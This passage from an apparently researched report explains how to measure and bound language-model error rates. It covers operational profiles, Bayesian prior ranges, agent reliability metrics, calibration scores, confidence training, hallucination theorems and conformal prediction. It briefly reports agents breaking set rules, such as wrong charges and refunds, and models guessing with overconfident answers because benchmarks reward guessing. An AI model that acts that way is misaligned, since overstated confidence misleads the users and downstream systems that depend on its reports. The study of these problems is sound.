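According to the same chapter, failure-free operation counts as evidence only if the software stayed exactly the same, the inputs had the same distribution as future inputs will, and the oracle caught every failure. The chapter describes these conditions as nearly impossible to meet for most software, and they are no easier to meet for a language model.

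Engineers call the distribution of inputs in actual use the operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much it matters. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another. If a tenth of a user's questions resembled the harder test and the rest resembled the easier one, the model would get 87% right. If nine tenths resembled the harder test, it would get 59% right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the mix affects it much less. The 55% looks suspiciously low, given that the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82% on the same test, but the same calculation applies to any model that is more accurate on some kinds of question than others.

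A score on a public benchmark therefore bounds the error rate only for questions like those in the benchmark. For the invoice reader, the right test set is a random sample of the invoices the company receives. A convenience sample of 100 invoices from each of three suppliers gives 300 results but covers only three layouts, so the $3/n$ rule would give far too low a bound for other suppliers.

Graders also make mistakes, which can make the bound too low or too high. If a grader overlooks a fifth of the wrong answers at random, 300 tests with no recorded errors support an error-rate bound of 1.25% instead of 1%. But a grader who always accepts an invoice's subtotal as its total will never record that error, however many invoices the model reads. A grader who wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers makes the bound too high. A perfect model would have about 30 recorded errors in 3,000 tests, and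 the bound would be about 1.4%. People can correct this by rechecking the few rejected answers, but to find overlooked errors they have to recheck the much larger number of accepted ones.

Widely used tests contain these mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and left out 24 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions in them. Measured accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining 26.

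The count of error-free replies starts again whenever the model version or the prompt changes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.7 in April 2026, 143 days later. Suppose a company adopted each model on its release day and wanted to show an error rate of one in a million from live use. It would have needed three million error-free replies in those 143 days, or about 21,000 a day, all graded correctly.

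### Stating reliability as a range

Old test results are still useful after a change, because the new version probably resembles the old one. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor can use them to form an initial belief about the error rate, called a prior, and then update it with new test results. Reasonable assessors can choose different priors, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed a method called HIP-LLM that uses a set of priors and reports the range of conclusions.

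A simplified case shows the effect. Let the prior count as $a$ right answers and $b$ wrong ones that the assessor has in effect already seen. After $n$ tests without an error, the average estimate of the error rate is

$$\frac{b}{n + a + b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ can each be anything from 1 to 3, the estimated error rate ranges from 0.33% to 0.99% after 300 clean tests, and from 0.03% to 0.10% after 3,000. The upper end is still three times the lower because the tests found no errors, so the error count in the estimate comes entirely from the prior.

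HIP-LLM adds a hierarchy to this. Tasks belong to domains, such as coding and reasoning, which divide into subdomains. Results in one subdomain shift the estimates for others in the same domain, but the method treats separate domains as independent. It weights each domain and subdomain by its share of actual use. The output is a range for the probability that the next $n$ tasks will all succeed. For the four models tested, two each from OpenAI and Anthropic, the expected probability of success on a single task was about 0.80 to 0.87, and the probability that all $n$ tasks would succeed fell steeply as $n$ grew.

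These figures assume that every task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones, that the grader is perfect, and that the assessor knows the operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data, so they weighted the tasks by benchmark size, which gave a mix of 85% reasoning and 15% coding. All four models scored below 50% on both coding benchmarks, so someone who used them only for such coding tasks would have seen a far higher failure rate than the overall figure.

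With enough tests, using a range of priors made little difference. In a simulation with a true success rate of 58.6% and 1,900 tests, HIP-LLM, which uses a range of priors, gave a 90% interval from 54.5% to 61.0%. An ordinary Bayesian model with a single neutral prior gave 54.9% to 60.6%. For a company with a few thousand graded cases, getting the operational profile right is likely to matter more than the choice of prior.

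### Measuring agents by more than accuracy

HIP-LLM's assumptions exclude agents that carry memory from one task to the next. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, argue that the classical definition of reliability doesn't yet fit agents at all, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which tasks will arrive or under what conditions. They measured twelve properties instead, in four groups:

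| Group | What the metrics cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Outcome, kinds of action, order of actions and resources used when a task is repeated | Outcomes vary between runs; agents choose similar actions in different orders |
| Robustness (3) | Accuracy after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions, as a share of normal accuracy | High for faults and formats, uneven for rewording |
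| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two | Average confidence is more realistic; separation has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety (2) | How often agents break set rules, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

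OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. The benchmarks were the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, which require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while the reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

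An earlier version of the study covered 14 models over 18 months. Four readers found a mistake in its formula for the consistency of outcomes. The conference version corrects the mistake and includes newer models, and the main finding is the same.

The way the study scores consistency explains part of the gap. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest has an accuracy of 50% and an outcome consistency of 1, the maximum. If it improves and starts solving the failed tasks half the time, its accuracy rises to 75% but its consistency drops to 0.5, although it does no worse on any task. Rabanser and colleagues would reply that the original agent fails on a fixed set of tasks, which a developer can identify and keep away from it. That is an advantage when the developer can recognise those tasks in advance, but the improved agent is more useful when a program can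 check each result and try again.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss other objections in *New Paper*, a blog post on the earlier version. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running the experiments. Reliability might also stop mattering as a separate property once accuracy is high enough. They accept this in principle, but put the threshold for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy and doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so they don't believe the straight-line projection from their data, which would reach perfect reliability in three years.

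Neither benchmark could show that an agent had reached that threshold. The 95% upper confidence bound on an agent's error rate would be 10.9% if it solved all 26 τ-bench tasks and 1.8% if it solved all 165 GAIA tasks. Running each task five times doesn't lower these bounds, because it adds no new tasks. Supporting 99.9% accuracy with the same confidence would take about 3,000 different tasks without a failure, and 99.999% would take about 300,000. The tasks would have to be drawn from real use and all completed by the same version of the agent.

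## Can a model's stated confidence be relied on?

A model's stated confidence can help a downstream system decide which answers to check, but it isn't a bound. The figure may be wrong, and even when it is right on average, it can be far off for a particular user. Training can make stated confidence much more accurate, but the improvement often shrinks on tasks unlike the training tasks.

### Measuring calibration

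A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its share of right answers. Of the answers it gives at 70% confidence, for example, 70% should be right. Suppose a model reads 100 invoices. It states 90% confidence in 60 of the totals, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 26 (65%) are right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

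$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here that gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The result depends partly on how many bins the tester chooses.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

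At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong answer adds 0.81. The score for the 100 invoices is 0.194, and lower is better.

A model can do well on both measures even if its confidence doesn't show which answers are doubtful. The example model got 74 of 100 totals right. If it had stated 74% confidence for every total, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.192, slightly better than its actual score. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.59 for the original confidence figures and 0.50, no better than chance, for the constant 74%.

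A model can be well calibrated on average even when its stated confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training models to state their confidence. On mathematics problems, one method gave a 30-billion-parameter model a low ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, where 0.5 is chance. The model was 82.8% accurate and had a Brier score of 0.143. Stating 82.8% confidence for every answer would have given it a slightly better score of 0.142.

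### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A program can read confidence from the model's token probabilities, or it can ask the model to write a number after its answer. Because the written number is generated text, it can change with the wording of the prompt, and it may reflect tendencies such as rounding to 90 or 95. But a program can ask any model for a written number, while providers of hosted models often withhold token probabilities.

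Token probabilities need interpretation too, because they apply to strings, and several strings can mean the same thing. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example. With one prompt, a model assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". With a reworded prompt, it assigns them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total probability assigned to an urgent case is 0.60 both times.

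Even that total is the probability that the model will use certain wording, which may differ from the probability that the patient is urgent. In the same example, past cases might show that patients who get a total of 0.60 are urgent only 51% of the time. After grouping phrases by meaning, Dixon therefore fits a correction on cases with known probabilities. In tests with two models, using market reports and simulated data, probabilities obtained from the models' phrases were more accurate than the numbers the models gave. These phrase-based probabilities were largely stable when the prompt was paraphrased, but the order of the evidence still affected them.

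Reasoning models pose a further difficulty because once their reasoning has ended in "27", they are almost certain to answer 27, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The probability of the answer tokens then mostly measures how reliably the model copies its own conclusion.

### Why calibration is not a bound for each user

Say a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 900 are right. Its calibration is perfect. But 500 of the questions come from one group of users, for whom every answer is right, and 500 from another, for whom 400 are right:

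| Users | Stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 90% | 500 of 500 (100%) |
| Second group | 90% | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Everyone | 90% | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

Someone in the second group who plans for one error in ten will get one in five, even though the ECE is zero. If the model stated 100% for the first group and 80% for the second, the ECE would still be zero, but the Brier score would fall from 0.09 to 0.08. The Brier score therefore improves when the model separates the groups, but a tester who sees only the 0.09 can't tell that the groups differ.

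Checking calibration for each group helps if the tester knows which groups matter and has enough graded answers from each. A group of invoices may itself include a supplier whose invoices the model always misreads. A calibration figure, like an accuracy score, depends on the mix of questions in the test.

### How well models state their confidence

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, released in 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 200 private multiple-choice questions three times, giving a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100. A quarter of the questions require picturing physical situations, a quarter require precise arithmetic, and a quarter require recalling a particular word from a well-known book. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a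 certain day. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

The table shows six of the models and the volunteer. The last column is $a(1-a)$, the Brier score of someone with accuracy $a$ who always states a confidence of $a$.

| | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
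| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration diverge, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. Their main evidence is the Brier score, on which it ties with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 make the point better. They answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but Gemini's calibration error was twice as large.

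The study also reports that five models did worse than random guessing, but this is less serious than it sounds. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The score is low because the guesser expects to be wrong and usually is. Compared with always stating their own average accuracy as their confidence, two of the five models did better, two did about the same, and only Flash-Lite did much worse. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

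The volunteer did best by the same comparison. Their confidence figures gave a Brier score of 0.105, roughly half the 0.208 they would have scored by stating the same confidence for every answer, and they also had the lowest ECE. This result shows how much room the models had to improve, but one person can't represent people in general, and a test with a quarter of its questions unknowable isn't a typical workload.

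### Why training for right answers can spoil calibration

Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then adjust its behaviour (post-training). Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

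Training that rewards a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of its stated confidence, does not correct overconfidence. Finlay and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics, then tested it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 59.9%, but the ECE also rose, from 0.248 to 0.400, and the Brier score was 0.399. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would score 0.401 on both measures, so this model must have been nearly certain of almost every answer it gave.

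The remedy is to include the confidence in the reward, using a proper scoring rule, which is one that gives the best expected score for stating the true probability. The Brier score is proper. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. With $q = 0.7$, stating 70% costs 0.21 on average and stating 100% costs 0.30. Without the squares the incentive would be wrong: stating 70% would cost 0.42 and stating 100% only 0.30, so exaggeration would pay.

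The reward also has to include correctness. A model trained on the Brier score alone could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward of $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, which equals one point for correctness minus the Brier penalty. On factual questions, the results before and after training were:

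| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Wrong answers with confidence above 70% | 88.6% | 3.9% |

The last row matters most to a downstream system, because it would let confident errors through. Before training, stating 34.5% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.226, less than half the model's actual score. After training, the model's own confidence figures beat a constant, which would have scored 0.230. Training made the model express doubt far more accurately but taught it hardly any new facts, and it still got almost two answers in three wrong.

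Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a warning marker during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable, so that the surrounding program could look up information before the model answered. The model received the lowest reward for a wrong answer without a warning. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a warning rose from 38.0% to 58.7%, so about four in ten wrong answers still had no warning.

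### Does better calibration carry over to new tasks?

Finlay and colleagues ask for confidence twice. Before the model reasons, it estimates its chance of solving the problem, and training compares this with its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates whether that particular answer is right. They trained only on mathematics. These are the ECEs of the 30-billion-parameter model's final estimates:

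| Test | Before training | Trained for right answers only | Trained with both confidence estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.399 |

The mathematics figure makes the model look slightly better calibrated than it is, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which version of the model to report. They did not use the other three tests for that choice. Calibration carried over almost perfectly to GPQA but badly to SimpleQA, where the model answered about 5% of questions correctly and its confidence probably averaged around 45%. That was a big improvement on near-certainty, but a company that had tested only on mathematics and GPQA would have had no reason to expect such a large gap between confidence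 and accuracy.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of training an open model with 8 billion parameters. The training used mathematics, where the average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 across the methods. On other tasks it ranged from 0.24 to 0.48, and for two of the methods it was more than twice as high as on mathematics.

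They trace part of the problem to the confidence figures that models give before this training starts. In three open models, fewer than 5% of answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and wrong answers also had high figures. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the outputs it tries. The push towards or away from a figure is at most proportional to how often the model produces it, so a model that almost never writes "30%" is rarely rewarded for using it correctly. After training with one of the methods, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

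Their solution is to fine-tune the model on the whole range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 60% of the answers are right, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples for each target. This lowered the average ECE outside mathematics to between 0.17 and 0.19 for all five methods, which is still too high to read a stated 90% as an error rate of 10%.

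### Calibration and false statements

Calibration can also conflict with truthfulness. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model whose output matches its training text too closely must make some false statements, known as hallucinations. Calibration here refers to the text a model generates, not the confidence it states. Roughly, a model is calibrated if the claims it generates with a given probability are, on average, equally common in real text.

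The proof is about arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. Any training set will be missing some true facts of this kind. Statisticians estimate how often a new document would contain one of the missing facts by taking the share of facts in the training set that appear exactly once, a method due to Alan Turing. If half of the lunch reports appear exactly once, about half of future reports will be new.

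A calibrated model has to give unseen claims roughly the same total probability as they have in real text. It has no way to tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With $n$ training documents, the theorem states that, with probability at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

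This is a lower bound on the error rate, whereas a downstream system needs an upper bound. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one such fact, that documents are independent draws from an unchanging world, and that the model writes without a prompt. Without these simplifications, a real model would probably do worse. The more restrictive assumption is that, after training, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true, which excludes facts that follow a pattern, such as arithmetic. Facts that appear many times in the training text, such as capital cities, don't raise the bound.

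Birthdays show how much the details matter. Each true date has 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and this version of the theorem gives no useful limit. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know", and in doing so they also tightened it:

$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{share seen once} - \frac{2}{|\text{wrong answers}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

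Here, the number of wrong answers is the minimum across all questions, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is the miscalibration. If 20% of birthdays appear only once among 100 million training examples, a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining should keep $\delta$ small. If a model gives too much total probability to the strings it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions. Pretraining rewards better predictions, so it should remove such an imbalance. Post-training uses other objectives and can move the model away from calibration in this sense, which is why they regard hallucination as inevitable only for models that have not been post-trained.

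Giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed under similar assumptions that any model, calibrated or not, will very probably hallucinate if it gives substantial probability to statements outside its training data. Their framework counts a statement as a fact only if it can occur in the source of the training text, so it doesn't cover a model that reaches a new truth by reasoning.

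### Saying "I don't know"

A model can avoid these errors by abstaining, or declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple model that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because its output doesn't resemble its training text, but it could still state its confidence accurately.

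Models guess instead partly because most tests reward it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. They propose telling the model a threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for abstaining. A model that is right with probability $q$ then gains from answering only if

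$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $q > t$. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

Telling models how their answers will be scored can change which one is more accurate. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When the questions included the scoring rules, GPT-5-mini was more accurate.

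They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Errors fell for all four models, but so did the number of correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

A downstream system can use the same kind of instruction to request an answer only when the model is more than 85% confident, but that doesn't limit the error rate to 15%. The model with the two groups of users would answer all 1,000 questions, since it states 90% confidence each time, and 20% of the second group's answers would still be wrong. The system needs past cases with known answers to find a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level, even if only on average.

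## Can past cases be used to guarantee an error rate on new ones?

Past cases with known answers can guarantee an average error rate on new ones if the new cases are of the same kind and the model runs the same way on both. The method, called conformal prediction, needs some measure of how doubtful an answer looks, such as the model's confidence, and uses the past cases to find the threshold that gives the chosen error rate. The guarantee holds even if the measure is poor, but the answers become vaguer or rarer.

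### How a ranking becomes a guarantee

A company might use a model to sort invoices into expense categories. For each invoice, the model gives every category a probability. The program keeps every category whose probability is above a cut-off, rather than only the most probable one, and these categories form a prediction set. The set covers the invoice if it contains the right category, and coverage is the probability that this happens.

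To choose the cut-off, the company needs a calibration set, which here is 99 past invoices whose right categories it knows and which were not used to train the model. Each invoice's score is one minus the probability the model gave to the right category. A high score means the model was badly wrong.

When a new invoice arrives, nobody knows its right category, so the company can't compute its score. But it can reason about where that score would rank if it assumes the 99 old invoices and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Independent random draws from one population satisfy this. Under this assumption, and leaving ties aside, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99 old scores, which the company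 therefore uses as its threshold.

If that score is 0.70, the program keeps every category with a probability of at least 0.30. An invoice with 0.55 for travel, 0.35 for training and 0.10 for equipment gets the set "travel or training". An invoice with 0.95 for travel gets "travel" alone.

In general, with $n$ past cases and a target error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

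$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The argument does not depend on the model being good or its probabilities being accurate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that even random scores would give valid sets. These sets would contain just enough random categories to reach 90%, so they would be useless.

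If $k$ is larger than $n$, no past score is high enough and the set has to include every category. A 10% target therefore needs at least 9 past cases, and a 1% target needs at least 99. Those 99 cases are far fewer than the 299 error-free tests that establish a 1% limit with 95% confidence, because the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn.

The company draws only one calibration set, and the coverage it actually gets depends on which invoices are in that set. If the cases are independent draws, the coverage of a threshold based on 99 cases follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 6% of such calibration sets would give a threshold that covers fewer than 85% of new invoices. With 1,000 past cases, coverage usually falls between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and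 Bates consider a set of that size sufficient for most purposes.

A company that wants confidence in its own threshold can choose a stricter one. With 99 past cases, taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives at least 95% confidence that coverage is 90% or more. The sets are then larger, because they cover 95% of new invoices on average.

### Removing doubtful claims from a text

Prediction sets work when there are only a few categories, but a free-text answer has too many acceptable wordings for a list of them to be useful. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, address this by making a single answer less specific until it is likely to be true. For example, "She was born in 1942 in Toronto" can become "She was born in 1942", which claims less and so is more likely to be true.

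Their program has GPT-4 write an answer and split it into separate claims, then scores each claim. The best scoring method was to have GPT-4 write five more answers and count how many contained the claim. The program then drops the claims that score too low and has GPT-4 join the rest into a new text.

The past cases determine how low a claim's count must be for the program to drop it. Suppose an answer has four claims, which appear in 5, 4, 2 and 1 of the other answers, and only the third is false. The program must drop every claim with a count of 2 or less to remove the false one, so the answer's score is 2. An answer without false claims gets the lowest possible score. The rest of the method is the same as for the invoices. With 99 annotated answers and a 10% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, and on average at least 90% of new answers will contain no false claims after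 trimming.

Mohri and Hashimoto annotated GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets: requests for biographies, questions that people had typed into Google, and mathematics problems. Fewer than a third of the original biographies were free of false claims. Removing around half of the claims raised that share to about 80%. About three quarters of the original answers to the Google questions were correct, and removing a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points. On the mathematics problems, removing a tenth of the claims raised the share of correct answers by a similar amount.

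They also split each dataset at random into 25 calibration cases and 25 test cases, 1,000 times. On average the results matched the target closely, but the share of correct answers varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Some of that variation comes from having only 25 cases in each test set.

The examples show what answers can lose under this method. GPT-4 had listed four people called John Estes, and the trimmed text described only one, a blues guitarist. In a mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add $i^5$, $i^{-25}$ and $i^{45}$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. It got the second term wrong and gave the sum as $3i$ instead of $i$. The program removed the mistake and the final answer, so the user received two correct steps and an unfinished sum. An answer with no claims left also counts as correct.

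The guarantee also depends on which claims the annotators accept as true, and Mohri and Hashimoto accepted subjective statements as well as factual ones. It also assumes that GPT-4 adds nothing when it joins the remaining claims together.

### Declining to answer

A program can also keep every answer whole and withhold the doubtful ones. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues had Google's Gemini Pro answer each question once at temperature zero and ten more times at a higher temperature. The model then compared the first answer with the other ten. If enough matched, the program returned the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

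The required number of matches is the lowest one that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers given in past cases} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra 1 allows for the new answer being wrong. With 99 past cases and a 10% target, the program may get at most nine of those cases wrong.

The table shows results for a 10% target on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. Each row is an average over ten random calibration sets.

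| Past cases | Wrong answers allowed in them | Questions answered wrongly | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 2.3% | 58.3% |
| 20 | 1 | 7.4% | 13.5% |
| 100 | 9 | 6.8% | 12.3% |
| 3,200 | 319 | 6.5% | 11.2% |

With 15 past cases, the formula allows no wrong answers, so the program declined more than half of the questions. Adding more cases after the first hundred made little difference. The error rate stayed below 10% partly because the number of matches is a whole number, so the threshold can move only in steps.

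These error rates are shares of all questions, including those the program declined. A program that receives 1,000 questions, declines 800 and gets 100 of the other 200 wrong meets a 10% target, yet half of the answers it gives a downstream system are wrong. The simple formula can't limit the error rate among the answers given, because it requires that a stricter threshold never raise that rate. A stricter threshold can raise it by removing a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

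The error limit must also allow for mistakes in grading. A program graded the long answers by asking the model how similar each one was to the reference answer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 of these judgements by hand and calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one. A measured limit of 10% therefore supports only the claim that the true error rate is at most 15%.

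A mistake the model makes every time, such as giving the subtotal, gets the highest possible number of matches. If the model makes such mistakes on more than 10% of invoices, the only way to meet a 10% target is to decline every invoice.

### Choosing among whole answers

Removing claims works badly when later claims depend on earlier ones, as in a proof. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) selects among complete answers instead. For each prompt, the model writes 20 answers. A second model gives each claim a confidence rating from 0 to 1, assuming the earlier claims are right, and the program multiplies these ratings to score the whole answer. It then picks at random among the answers whose score reaches a threshold.

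Sometimes no answer reaches the threshold, so the program always includes "I don't know" as an option, with a fixed weight of 0.1 in the experiments. The 20 answers split the other 0.9 equally, at 0.045 each. If five pass, their combined weight is 0.225, and the program abstains with probability 0.1/0.325, or about 31%. If all 20 pass, it abstains 10% of the time, and if none pass, it always abstains.

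The past cases again determine the threshold. For each past prompt, the program calculates how often, at each possible threshold, it would return an answer with a false claim. This rate can rise as the threshold gets stricter, so the program replaces each rate with the highest rate for that prompt at the same threshold or any stricter one. It then picks the lowest threshold at which the average of these rates, with the same allowance for the new case, meets the target.

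In the experiments, Llama-3.3-70B wrote biographies and solved mathematics problems, and both this method and Mohri and Hashimoto's met their error targets. On mathematics, trimming left a high share of solutions incomplete once the target for correct answers reached 60%. As the target became stricter, posterior sampling declined more problems, but a larger share of the solutions it returned were complete.

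The results for biographies were more mixed. An AI judge preferred the whole biographies to the trimmed ones when it compared only the answers given. When refusals counted too, the trimmed biographies scored higher because the judge preferred a short text to none. The whole biographies that were returned were also slightly less likely to be entirely true than the trimmed ones. The guarantee permits this because it too counts errors as a share of all prompts, including those refused.

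A company can choose between these methods based on what its downstream system can use. A payment system can't use a half-finished calculation, so abstention is the better choice there. A researcher collecting background facts may be happy with a shorter text.

### Why the average can hide bad cases

None of these guarantees applies to a particular answer or group of cases. Coverage is an average, like the invoice reader's error rate, so it can meet its target even when every case from a small supplier is wrong.

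The same problem arises when a program acts only on some of its prediction sets. It might file an invoice automatically when the set contains one category and send it to a person when the set contains two or more. With 90% coverage, about 100 of 1,000 sets miss the right category. If 500 of the sets contain a single category and all the misses are among them, the program misfiles about 20% of the invoices it files automatically.

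The company can fix this for groups it knows in advance by calibrating on each group separately, but each group then needs enough past cases of its own. A 1% target needs at least 99 past invoices per supplier, and a supplier that sends three a year would take 33 years to provide them.

Coverage of 90% for every individual input would be better, but no useful method can guarantee it without assumptions about the data. Vladimir Vovk proved this in 2012, as did Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, and *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Suppose a doctor wants to predict how far a drug will lower one patient's blood pressure. If patients' measurements vary continuously, no past case will exactly match this patient.

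A second population could match the first except in a tiny group of patients very similar to this one, for whom the drug has a completely different effect. If the group is small enough, the past cases almost certainly include nobody from it. They would then look the same for both populations, so the method must give the same range for both. But the method guarantees 90% coverage in both, so the range must include the different effect at least 90% of the time. The same is true of every possible effect, so the expected length of the range is infinite. For a multiple-choice question, the set would have to include each option at least 90% of the time.

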